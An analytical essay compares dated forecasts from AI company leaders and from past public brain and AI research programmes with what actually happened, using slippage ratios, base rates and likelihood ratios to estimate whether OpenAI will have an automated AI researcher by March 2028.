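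The dates may be sincere. In 2025 Amodei told his audience that progress might stop within months and that people might spend ten years laughing at him, an unusual admission for someone selling AI. He and Altman have also attached warnings about lost jobs and loss of control to their forecasts. Sincere forecasters can still be biased, because people who expect slow progress are less likely to found an AI company or persuade investors to fund one.

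Companies have more power than most public programmes to make their forecasts come true. Anthropic can give its engineers the newest tools and reorganise their work around them, and OpenAI could decide what its intern had to do. Neither company has that control over the rest of the software industry.

### Scorecard

The ratios are measured from the date of each forecast. "Early 2027" is taken to end on 30 April, the last day of the first third of the year. Musk's forecasts are read broadly, as requiring AI to be smarter than people in general and not just at particular tasks. The delay for all software is counted only up to January 2026, the date of the latest figure.

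| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | 5 July 2027 | Not yet due; replaced in May 2024 if the plan ended with the team | – | – |
| Same | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | 5 July 2027 | Unscorable; no published accounts | – | – |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, on OpenAI | AI research intern | 30 Sept 2026 | Met on time, 6 Sept 2026, by OpenAI's own measure | 24 days early | 0.93 |
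| Same | Automated AI researcher | 31 March 2028 | Not yet due | – | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei's talk | AI writes 90% of code at Anthropic | 10 Sept 2025 | Met late, June to Sept 2026 | 9 to 13 months | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Same | AI writes 90% of all code | 10 Sept 2025 | Missed; 20% to 40% in most businesses in Jan 2026 | At least 4 months | At least 1.8 |
| Same | AI writes essentially all code at Anthropic | 10 March 2026 | Missed; over 80% in May 2026 | At least 2 months | At least 1.2 |
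| Same | Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 10 March 2029 | Not yet due | – | – |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | 30 April 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
| Fortune, on Amodei at Davos | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | Jan 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed | Over 1 year so far | At least 1.3 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed | 8 months so far | At least 1.3 |
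| Musk, 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 31 Dec 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, on AI 2027 | 85% on the software-repair test | Mid-2025 | Not met on time; 81% at the end of 2025 | At least 4 months | At least 1.8 |
| Same | Leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Met on time, about $20 billion | None | At most 1.0 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 31 Dec 2027 | Not yet due | – | – |

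## Which milestones were met, which were missed, and why

The scorecards of the public programmes contain 56 separate milestones that have come due or arrived early. Between nine and 19 of them arrived on time, depending on whether every doubtful case is counted against the programme or in its favour. Programmes were fairly good at building infrastructure and collecting data on schedule, and much worse at predicting when machines would gain new abilities.

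### The combined scorecard

The table counts each goal once, even if it appears in several documents. The main columns use the reading more favourable to the programme, and the last column shows how many milestones were on time even on the strictest reading. The table omits goals that are not yet due, two dates on Henry Markram's 2012 chart that had passed before he published it, and two Human Brain Project entries that each bundle several goals. It also omits the European Commission's projection of AI use because it was an extrapolation rather than a goal.

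The spending and infrastructure category covers shared research platforms, the Genesis Mission's administrative deadlines, and the size of China's AI industry and its first AI laws. Vehicles and simulated brains count as integrated systems because many parts have to work together. The MICrONS goal of human-like learning falls under scientific understanding because it depended on finding out how the brain learns.

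| Kind of milestone | Number | Met on time | Met late | Met by others | Missed | Replaced | Unscorable | On time, strictest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and infrastructure | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Maps and data | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Single measured abilities | 14 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated systems | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
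| Scientific understanding | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claims of leadership | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 56 | 19 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 9 |

Of the scorable infrastructure and data milestones, 12 of 16 were met on time, compared with 6 of 24 for abilities and systems. On the strictest reading, the figures are 6 of 14 and 2 of 24. The infrastructure and data total falls because some milestones become unscorable or not yet due. The gap is wide either way, although the success rate for infrastructure depends heavily on whose figures are used. Using iResearch's narrower measure of China's AI industry instead of CAICT's removes two of the eight successes.

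Three of the 11 milestones for complete systems were met on time, as were 3 of the 13 for single abilities, so the counts do not show that complete systems miss their dates more often. The comparison depends on how the four vehicle speeds are classified. If they count as single abilities, the figures become 1 of 7 and 5 of 17. The two kinds differ more in what happened later. Somebody has by now reached at least 11 of the 13 single abilities, if vocabulary alone is enough for the speech goals. On similarly generous terms, somebody has reached 8 of the 11 systems, but three of those are the same draft mouse brain, one is a human-scale simulation with much simplified neurons, and four are the vehicle speeds.

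A more serious weakness is that the different kinds of milestone come from different periods. Thirteen of the 14 single-ability milestones come from the Japanese and American programmes of the 1980s, while every infrastructure milestone comes from a programme that began in 2013 or later. Officials may have learned to make safer promises. Comparisons within one programme avoid this problem. The MICrONS teams produced most of the planned map but not the learning algorithms, and the Human Brain Project released its platforms early but dropped the goal of emulating the brain. Both cases agree with the totals, but there are only two.

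### The planning fallacy and the record of large projects

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) described a "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after many similar projects have run late. DARPA funded the report six years before publishing its Strategic Computing plan.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the way people plan. Planners think through the steps of their own project and ask what could go wrong. Each problem looks unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur can be high. If a project has ten parts and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is about 35%, assuming the delays are independent. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take. They noted that people often underestimate how long a project will take even when they are penalised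 for it, so salesmanship cannot be the whole cause. In later experiments, Buehler et al. (1994) found that people can doubt their predictions in general and still be optimistic about the task in front of them.

Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some forecasts have almost no useful precedents, such as a forecast of when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. A forecast of the first simulated human brain has the same problem, because planners have no completed examples to compare it with, as they do for dams.

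*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) compares forecasts with results for 2,062 projects of eight types. On average, costs were 39% higher than estimated at the time of the decision to build, and benefits, measured by use, were 6% lower. Railways cost 40% more than forecast and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Dams cost almost twice their estimates. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports preliminary results showing that dams took 45% longer than planned, a slippage ratio of 1.45.

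The ratio for dams is lower than the 1.8 for DARPA's trillion-operation computer, but the comparison makes the research programmes look better than they were. Builders eventually finish most dams, while many brain and AI goals have no final ratio because nobody has reached them.

Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one large project in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. He gets this figure by multiplying together a one-in-ten chance of meeting each target, which is valid only if the three kinds of failure are unrelated. But delays and cost overruns appear to be related, since in his own data each year of delay goes with about 4.6 percentage points of extra cost overrun. The true success rate is therefore probably higher, though still low.

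Other researchers dispute the explanation and some of the data. Love, Sing and colleagues (2019), in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, examined about $14 billion of transport projects in Hong Kong and found that 47% came in over or under their approved budgets. If planners were always too optimistic, there should be few underruns. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy comes from flawed methods. These critics attribute overruns largely to changes in project scope, according to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. Flyvbjerg replies that scope changes are real but are not the root cause, because planners keep underestimating them.

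Neither side of the dispute studied research programmes. The general lesson that planners should look at the record of similar projects still holds, but the size of the overruns on railways and dams is a poor guide to how late a brain simulation will be.

### Dates set to win funding

Planners may give an early date because they believe it or because it will help them get money. Flyvbjerg calls the second reason strategic misrepresentation, and contrasts it with optimism, which people do not notice in themselves. One engineer told a consultant that cost estimates were always too low because "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Kahneman and Flyvbjerg debated the two explanations in the Harvard Business Review in 2003. They later agreed that both explanations apply, and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

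Optimism and pressure for earlier dates both produce late projects, so they cannot be distinguished from a scorecard alone. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what the planners privately believed, and of these programmes only Strategic Computing left much of it. DARPA's director wanted products with delivery dates to satisfy Congress, and Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, added about 20% to the specialists' estimates. Kelly's change is the clearest sign of pressure for earlier dates, but he seems to have thought the specialists were too cautious, so it was partly optimism.

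The Human Brain Project also fits, since its promises grew while it was competing for up to €1 billion. But Markram had given an equally bold date on stage in 2009, more than a year before his consortium's early proposal, which suggests he believed it.

The Human Genome Project does not fit the idea that asking for money makes planners too bold. Its planners asked Congress for about $3 billion, yet they allowed 15 years and finished the gene-containing part in less than 13. China's State Council had no outside funder to persuade, and by the official count the country's AI industry passed its targets years early. That is consistent with the idea, because officials who set their own targets and answer for the results have a reason to choose easy ones.

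A programme can also get money with a cautious estimate, though planners who say they had to exaggerate may be right about their own sponsor. According to Flyvbjerg, NASA's engineers first priced the Apollo Moon programme at $10 billion. Its administrators told them they were wrong to assume everything would work, and the engineers raised the figure to $13 billion. The administrators then asked Congress for $20 billion and got it, and Apollo stayed within its budget.

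### Underestimating the work of integration

DARPA's self-driving vehicle is the best example of one late component delaying a whole system, since it depended on vision, planning and computing. Other examples are the Pilot's Associate, which combined several expert systems, and the Human Brain Project's robots, which the project only partly connected to its brain models.

The navy's fleet system was the most successful of DARPA's original applications, even though its engineers had to fit their software to live data and a working headquarters. They tested each version with navy staff, whereas the vehicle's engineers worked towards public demonstrations. Integration may be less of an obstacle when the people who need a system try it early and often.

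Several of the missed or late goals, such as extracting facts from news reports and reaching a trillion operations per second, required little integration. Underestimating the work of integration is therefore a good explanation of why complete machines stayed unfinished long after their parts were available, but a poor one of why the parts were late.

### Choosing one technical route too early

Flyvbjerg lists early commitment to a single concept among the usual weaknesses of very large projects. Managers who are committed to one design look less carefully at alternatives and find it harder to stop. Cantarelli, in *Kahneman’s legacy in project management*, connects this with Kahneman's research showing that people tend to reject a certain loss in favour of a gamble that could either recover it or make it larger.

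Japan's Fifth Generation project is the strongest example of committing to an approach too early, in its case logic programming and special hardware. Markram's plan to simulate the brain cell by cell is another, since nobody had convincingly simulated even a worm.

Results from groups outside the programmes also support this explanation. These groups reached eight of the milestones in the table, including four that the programmes had already dropped. For at least four of the eight, they used a method the planners had not chosen. Programs that learned, instead of following hand-written rules, reached the goals for Go, translation and fast road driving, and the human-scale simulations used far simpler neurons than Markram wanted.

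But DARPA had several designs for its fast computers, and the trillion-operation machine was still six years late. IARPA, by contrast, committed from the beginning to mapping a cubic millimetre of brain, and the teams did it almost on schedule with electron microscopes, which biologists had already used to map a worm's whole nervous system in the 1980s. Committing early to one route seems to do most harm when nobody has shown that it works on a smaller version of the same problem.

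Escalation of commitment is also less common in these programmes than in construction, because it is easier to close a research project than to leave a tunnel half dug. DARPA cancelled its vehicle less than four years after awarding the main contract, which is quick compared with the tunnel and railway projects that Flyvbjerg studies.

### Replacing the goal and choosing the evaluator

Programmes replaced six of the 56 goals before they were due. Counting these as misses would raise the number of missed milestones from 6 to 12. Similarly, Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, writes that the organisers of the London 2012 Olympics reset their budget, which made a large overrun look like a small underrun.

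The Human Brain Project fits this explanation closely, because the experts its funder chose did not assess the original aim of emulating the brain. Japan's review committee was similarly generous about the knowledge-storage machine, and in China a ministry's own institute decided what counted towards the industry targets.

Ten milestones in the table count as on time only under the more generous reading. Four of those grades rely on statements by the programme itself or by an institute under the same government: the two larger targets for China's core industry, the first version of the Genesis platform and the draft mouse brain.

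Official evaluators were not always lenient. The Human Brain Project's panel criticised the project severely in the detailed chapters of its report, and the Japanese committee admitted that its project had not developed the speech and picture interface. The genome project's leaders openly gave up their training target.

Replacing a goal can be the right decision, as it was when the Human Brain Project's mediators asked for objectives that it could reach. Replaced goals explain why official verdicts can be more favourable than the scorecards, but not why the original work was late.

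### The case for ambitious dates

Markram and the genome project's leaders both defended ambitious dates on the grounds that they help people coordinate their work. The genome project's weekly counts did help its managers, but the demonstration dates for DARPA's vehicle encouraged its engineers to avoid risks. This is probably because managers can count DNA bases without interrupting the sequencing, whereas engineers have to redirect their work to prepare for a demonstration.

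In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. Their ignorance gets worthwhile projects started, and their creativity then rescues them. He called this the Hiding Hand. If this pattern were typical, it would justify a good deal of optimism in official timelines.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, point out that Hirschman studied only 11 projects. They examined 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits, and found that extra benefits outweighed extra costs in 22% of them. One of these was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% above the forecast and benefits were 90% above it.

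Hirschman's defenders mostly object to the test. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, criticised the method rather than the principle. Graham Room, in *The Hiding Hand* (2018), accepted that Hirschman had presented the argument poorly but still valued much of his approach. Lavagnon Ika surveyed the supervisors of 161 World Bank projects and found the Hiding Hand four times as common as the planning fallacy.

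Flyvbjerg replied that supervisors remember their own projects too kindly, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success and only three as failure. The first objection is stronger. Ika found the planning fallacy in only 3% of projects, and the uneven scale is too small a bias to explain so low a figure, because even supervisors answering at random would have rated three projects in seven as failures.

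Some researchers now think a project can be both a failure and a success. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* (2025) describes a Danish tax project that was a failure or a success depending on whether one looked at the whole project or at the detail. The Human Brain Project could be described in much the same way.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's result is good evidence against relying on the Hiding Hand to rescue a railway project. It is weaker evidence about research, because they measured benefits by use in the first year of operation. They checked that projects with few users in the first year tend to have few later, but the main use of a discovery may come decades afterwards in another field. Woolcock (2019) quotes Hirschman's description of carrying out a project as "a long voyage of discovery", which fits brain mapping better than road building.

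### Would the by-products have come anyway?

The other common defence is that a programme leaves lasting by-products even if it misses its main goal. Japan's project trained hundreds of researchers, DARPA's money supported early parallel computers, and the Human Brain Project left an atlas that about 1,500 people a month were using in 2024. Flyvbjerg is sceptical of this argument. He cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% to a transport project's direct benefits and are sometimes counted twice.

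The percentage probably does not apply to research, where knowledge is the main product and can spread much further than the effects of a road. The warning about double counting still applies, because a programme that pays scientists to continue work they were already doing can claim all of their results even if it caused few of them.

The brain reconstruction BigBrain and both of the Human Brain Project's brain-inspired computers predate the project, which can be credited at most with developing and sharing them. The Munich team drove faster than DARPA's vehicle without DARPA's money, which suggests that motorway driving would have come anyway. By 1993, companies were also selling parallel computers that drew little on Japan's hardware.

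Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost would give better evidence. Reviewers' scores near the cut-off depend partly on luck, so the two groups should be similar at the start. If the winners later produced more data, software or trained researchers, the grant probably caused the difference. The four losing finalists in the European competition would be a poorer comparison, because they worked in different fields.

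Congress sharply cut the BRAIN Initiative's funding in 2024 and 2025, which offers another test of the programme's effect. If laboratories that lost grants keep producing at the same rate with money from elsewhere, the programme was partly replacing other funding, but if their work stops, it was funding work that nobody else would. Researchers would have to allow for the delay between a cut and its effect on publications, and for the possibility that the weakest laboratories lost their money first.

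Trained people are the hardest by-product to credit to a programme, because talented students might have learned similar skills elsewhere. An evaluator would need to follow their careers and those of students from comparable laboratories outside the programme. A programme's own reports, on which the Human Brain Project's panel mainly relied, can show how many people and tools it supported but not how many there would have been without it.

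The MICrONS map is among the results most likely to have been caused by the programme that funded it. It required three institutions to work on the same mouse, and no other group published a mammalian map of that size with recorded activity in the same period. Other funders might have paid for a similar map later, so the fair measure of IARPA's contribution is how many years sooner the map was made, and nobody can observe that directly.

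## How much weight to give an official date

Public programmes met either 9 of 40 or 19 of 42 scorable milestones on time, depending on how strictly one reads the promises. This gives a rough probability that a new official date will hold. The record is short, so it helps to compare it with studies that scored much larger sets of forecasts.

### Larger collections of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright suggested that computing forecasts did better because the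 field's capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and its costs were falling, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Older predictions did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, and that experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

Two studies from the same American consultancy applied a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Fye and colleagues scored about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). About 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14%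 of longer ones.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did not find that drop. Mullins took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcomes of 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 37% for those over 20 years. The rule for counting a forecast as a success favours long forecasts, because it allows a 30-year forecast to be wrong by up to nine years in either direction.

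Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those from expert panels 16%. Random guessing would score 21%. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the expert panels scored below it, and the statistical test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low figure may reflect that panel more than experts in general.

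Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher score. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, communications and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

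Their test was easier because a forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had a proven prototype, a product on sale or an experimental version in use by 2020, however early it had appeared. By a similarly generous standard, someone has now achieved 19 of the 24 scorable abilities and systems that the public programmes promised (79%), although only six arrived on time. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what will eventually exist than when it will appear.

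| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Good and timely, in a panel's view | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of 10 years or more | Same | 35% |
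| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Working version anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average rating) |

### Too early or too late?

Both consultancy studies found that, among events that happened, forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. In Mullins's final sample of 423 forecasts, the comparison excludes 187 that had no date of fulfilment. Many of these were presumably too early.

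Of the 58 expert forecasts in the final sample, nearly all from RAND, only 19 came true, but those 19 came true on average about six years sooner than the experts had expected. Forecasts that extended trends were much closer, giving dates about half a year too early on average. In Kott and Perconti's set, 13 of the 43 forecasts about weapons, protection and vehicles failed, compared with 2 of the 38 about information technology. Recent forecasts of AI test scores have often been too late. For example, a model solved the school mathematics problems three years before the date professional forecasters had given.

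Forecasts of human-level AI have mostly been too early so far. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions. They classed 62 as expert, and 21 of those put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than amateurs.

That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how a person had arrived at the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Both researchers accepted the correction. In Armstrong's new count, 54% of predictions by researchers on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The correction overturns the finding that expertise is worthless, but people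 still tended to put human-level AI about 20 years away.

### Estimating a success rate

A count of past hits gives a starting probability. With k hits in n cases, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so that a short record doesn't give an estimate of 0% or 100%. A programme with no hits in three attempts gets 20% instead of 0%.

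The table applies the formula to the public programmes' milestones, leaving out those that nobody can score.

| Kind of milestone | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 of 42, giving 45% | 9 of 40, giving 24% |
| Infrastructure and data | 12 of 16, giving 72% | 6 of 14, giving 44% |
| Abilities and systems | 6 of 24, giving 27% | 2 of 24, giving 12% |

A government's target date for a database therefore deserves much more trust than its target date for a thinking machine. The figures are rough, because 6 hits among 24 abilities and systems would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 40% even if the cases were independent, which they are not.

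### Correcting the date

The simplest way to get a more realistic date is to multiply the forecast's length by the median slippage ratio of similar milestones. The median, the middle value when the ratios are in order, works better here than the average, which a few extremely late results would distort.

On the lenient reading, which counts results from other groups, 18 of the 24 abilities and systems have a slippage ratio. The median ratio is 1.1, which would turn a ten-year plan into an eleven-year one. But this calculation leaves out the six milestones that nobody has reached or can date, which include some of the worst delays.

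Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate survival times while some patients in a trial are still alive. They keep the living patients in the calculation, because dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Similarly, the six milestones without a ratio belong at the end of the list, counted as taking longer than the others. The median of the 24 is then about 1.35, midway between 1.2 and 1.5. On the strict reading, only about ten of the 24 have a known date, so the median falls among the unreached milestones and cannot be calculated.

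For comparison, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the median prediction in their AI 2027 scenario was coming true at 84% of the forecast pace, or taking about 1.2 times as long as forecast.

### What an announcement adds

Suppose a reader thinks a programme has a 30% chance of reaching its goal on time, and then its leaders announce a date. Suppose also that 90% of programmes that are on track announce a date, and that 70% of those that are not on track do the same because they need money too.

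Out of 1,000 such programmes, 300 are on track, and 270 of those announce a date. Of the 700 that are not on track, 490 announce one. So 270 of the 760 announcements, or 36%, come from programmes that are on track. An announcement therefore raises the reader's estimate that a programme is on track only from 30% to 36%.

The weight an official date deserves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a programme would announce the date if it were on track divided by the chance that it would do so if it were not. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and a ratio of 1 would make the announcement worthless as evidence. If only 10% of off-track programmes announced a date, the ratio would be 9 and the estimate would rise to 79%. A date is therefore more informative when missing it would have serious consequences for whoever announced it.

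With the original numbers, a refusal to give a date is stronger evidence than a date. Only 30 of the programmes on track refuse, compared with 210 of the others, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a programme is on track from 30% to about 13%.

Applying this update to the success rates in the table above would count the announcement twice. Those milestones all had announced dates, so the 27% rate already includes the effect of an announcement.

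### OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 OpenAI set March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher, and its leaders have since described the goal in different ways. The Decoder reported the original goal as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working alongside its staff. In September OpenAI described a system under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) described one that could set its own research questions.

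OpenAI will very probably meet the June version, and may already have done so, since its agents now work more hours than its researchers. The October version is much harder to meet, and the estimated chance of meeting it depends heavily on which reference class is used.

| Reference class | Record | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public programmes' abilities and systems, strict | 2 of 24 | 12% |
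| Dated forecasts by AI company leaders, strict | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| OpenAI's own dated goals, strict | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Public programmes' abilities and systems, lenient | 6 of 24 | 27% |
| Dated forecasts by AI company leaders, lenient | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Technology forecasts in Mullins's study | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Trend-based forecasts in Mullins's study | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| OpenAI's own dated goals, lenient | 1 of 1 | 67% |

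The five forecasts by company leaders are Dario Amodei's two about code, Elon Musk's first two about AI smarter than people, and OpenAI's about an AI research intern. The strict count for OpenAI treats its 2023 alignment plan as replaced and the intern milestone as unproven. There is some reason for doubt about the intern, since FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's September announcement met a version of the milestone that required the system to be autonomous.

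None of these classes is clearly the right one. OpenAI's own record is the most relevant but contains only one or two cases. Mullins's forecasts are numerous but range from space technology to household goods, and they counted as hits even if the event came up to 30% early or late. By that standard, OpenAI's forecast would be a hit if the milestone came any time from July 2027 to December 2028.

The public programmes' milestones for abilities and systems are a sensible starting point, because an automated researcher would be a new ability and would need many parts to work together. They give a probability of 12% to 27%. Since October 2025, OpenAI has announced its intern on time, but it wrote the definition itself, so it might well have made the announcement anyway. A likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7 for this evidence seems fair and raises the range to 14% to 32%.

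Outside evidence deserves more weight than an official date. If METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is three times as likely if an automated researcher arrives by March 2028 than if one doesn't, the estimated probability of arrival by then rises to between 33% and 59%. The factor of three is a guess. A factor of two gives 25% to 49%, and a factor of five gives 46% to 70%.

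Lifland and colleagues are more confident and think an even more capable system will probably arrive in 2027. They may be right, but they rely heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. About one in two is a reasonable estimate of the chance that OpenAI meets the October version on time.

The slippage ratios also give corrected dates. The end of March 2028 is 29 months after the announcement. A ratio of 1.1 moves the date to June 2028, and a ratio of 1.35 moves it to early 2029. The ratio of 1.8 for DARPA's trillion-operation computer would move it to March 2030.

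OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. In the summer of 2026 it paused a form of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. It wrote that it would slow or stop development again if it could not make a system safe enough. Such a delay would count as a miss without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### Does the old record apply?

The eight programmes are a small sample, skewed towards famous ones, but the larger studies give a partial check. With Mullins's leeway of 30% on either side, about 46% of the public programmes' abilities and systems would count as hits on the lenient reading and about 17% on the strict one. Mullins's figure for technology forecasts, 37%, lies between the two, so the famous programmes do not look unusually bad. Mullins's documents were not a random sample either, so the check is not conclusive. Open Philanthropy's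 *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found serious limitations in all the existing studies. Open Philanthropy also found it hard to learn much from Mullins's study, which it had commissioned.

A more substantial objection is that methods have changed since the 1980s. The programmes of that decade relied on hand-written rules, which did not improve much as computers got faster. Today's AI forecasters extend measurable trends, such as the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. The accuracy studies support this approach, since trend-based forecasts did best in Mullins's sample and computing forecasts did best in Albright's. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also concluded that models predict better than expert judgement.

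But a trend can be used to predict only the quantity it measures. Henry Markram extended the trend in supercomputer speed, and his date was only about a year and a half too early, but the simulated human brain he expected did not follow. Forecasters of automated research have a similar problem. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their method of extending the trend in task length had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear what length corresponded to fully automated programming, or whether any finite length did. They have since added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

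Forecasts based on trends also depend on steady work being enough. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which project managers can estimate fairly well, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since the nineteenth century. People proved it with AI in November 2026, so AI may be making some insights more like grind. If so, past delays are a poorer guide to future ones, and official dates could turn out too late as well as too early.

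Companies also know more than the governments that funded earlier programmes. But seeing unreleased models helps mainly in predicting near dates, and OpenAI set its 2028 date 29 months ahead, so that date depended mostly on work nobody had done yet. Private knowledge also helps outsiders only if it changes what a company announces. If a company would announce nearly the same date whatever its experiments showed, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

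Optimism affects insiders too. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates, because optimists tend to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. It still describes AI predictions as fairly informative. The best evidence comes from people who can see the private data but do not depend on the company's success, which is why METR's report moved forecasts more than OpenAI's announcement did.

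One programme's missed date is weak evidence about when another group will succeed by a different route. When DARPA cancelled its self-driving vehicle, a Munich group's vehicle was already driving faster. Whether OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 is therefore a separate question from whether anyone will. It is at least as likely that someone will have one by then as that OpenAI will, and probably a good deal more likely, because Anthropic and Google are working towards the same ability. However, the record of past programmes supports only a modest increase. Of the 18 abilities and systems that the programmes did not deliver on time, other groups had reached only one, the fast road vehicle, by the original date.

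### When to prepare

When to act on an official date depends on how much the reader trusts it, how serious the consequences of being unprepared would be, and how long preparation takes.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units if an automated researcher arrived by March 2028. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. Every estimate in the table for OpenAI's goal is above 10%, so people should buy the safeguard even if they disagree widely about the date. If it would prevent a loss of only 2 units, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the decision would depend heavily on the choice of reference class.

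Long preparations also have to start before anyone can be sure of the date. A government that needs two years to train evaluators and write rules would have had to start by March 2026 to be ready for OpenAI's date. A date of early 2029 would only give it until early 2027. Kott and Perconti make the same point about weapons, noting that a major American defence system often takes about 20 years to go from concept to first use, and that the underlying science can take another ten.

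They also warn that failing to foresee a technology is as serious an error as predicting one that never appears. Their study did not count unforeseen technologies, and neither can scorecards of official promises, which include only what was promised. Discounting official dates because earlier ones were missed therefore corrects for only one of the two errors.

Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Rules written for one kind of system may not fit the one that gets built, and money spent on a false alarm can't be spent on other risks. It makes sense to begin with measures that take a long time, cost little and would be useful at any date. Governments could agree now on a public test for an automated researcher and give independent evaluators access to the companies' data, then wait for the results before paying for measures that would be wasted if the date slipped to 2030.
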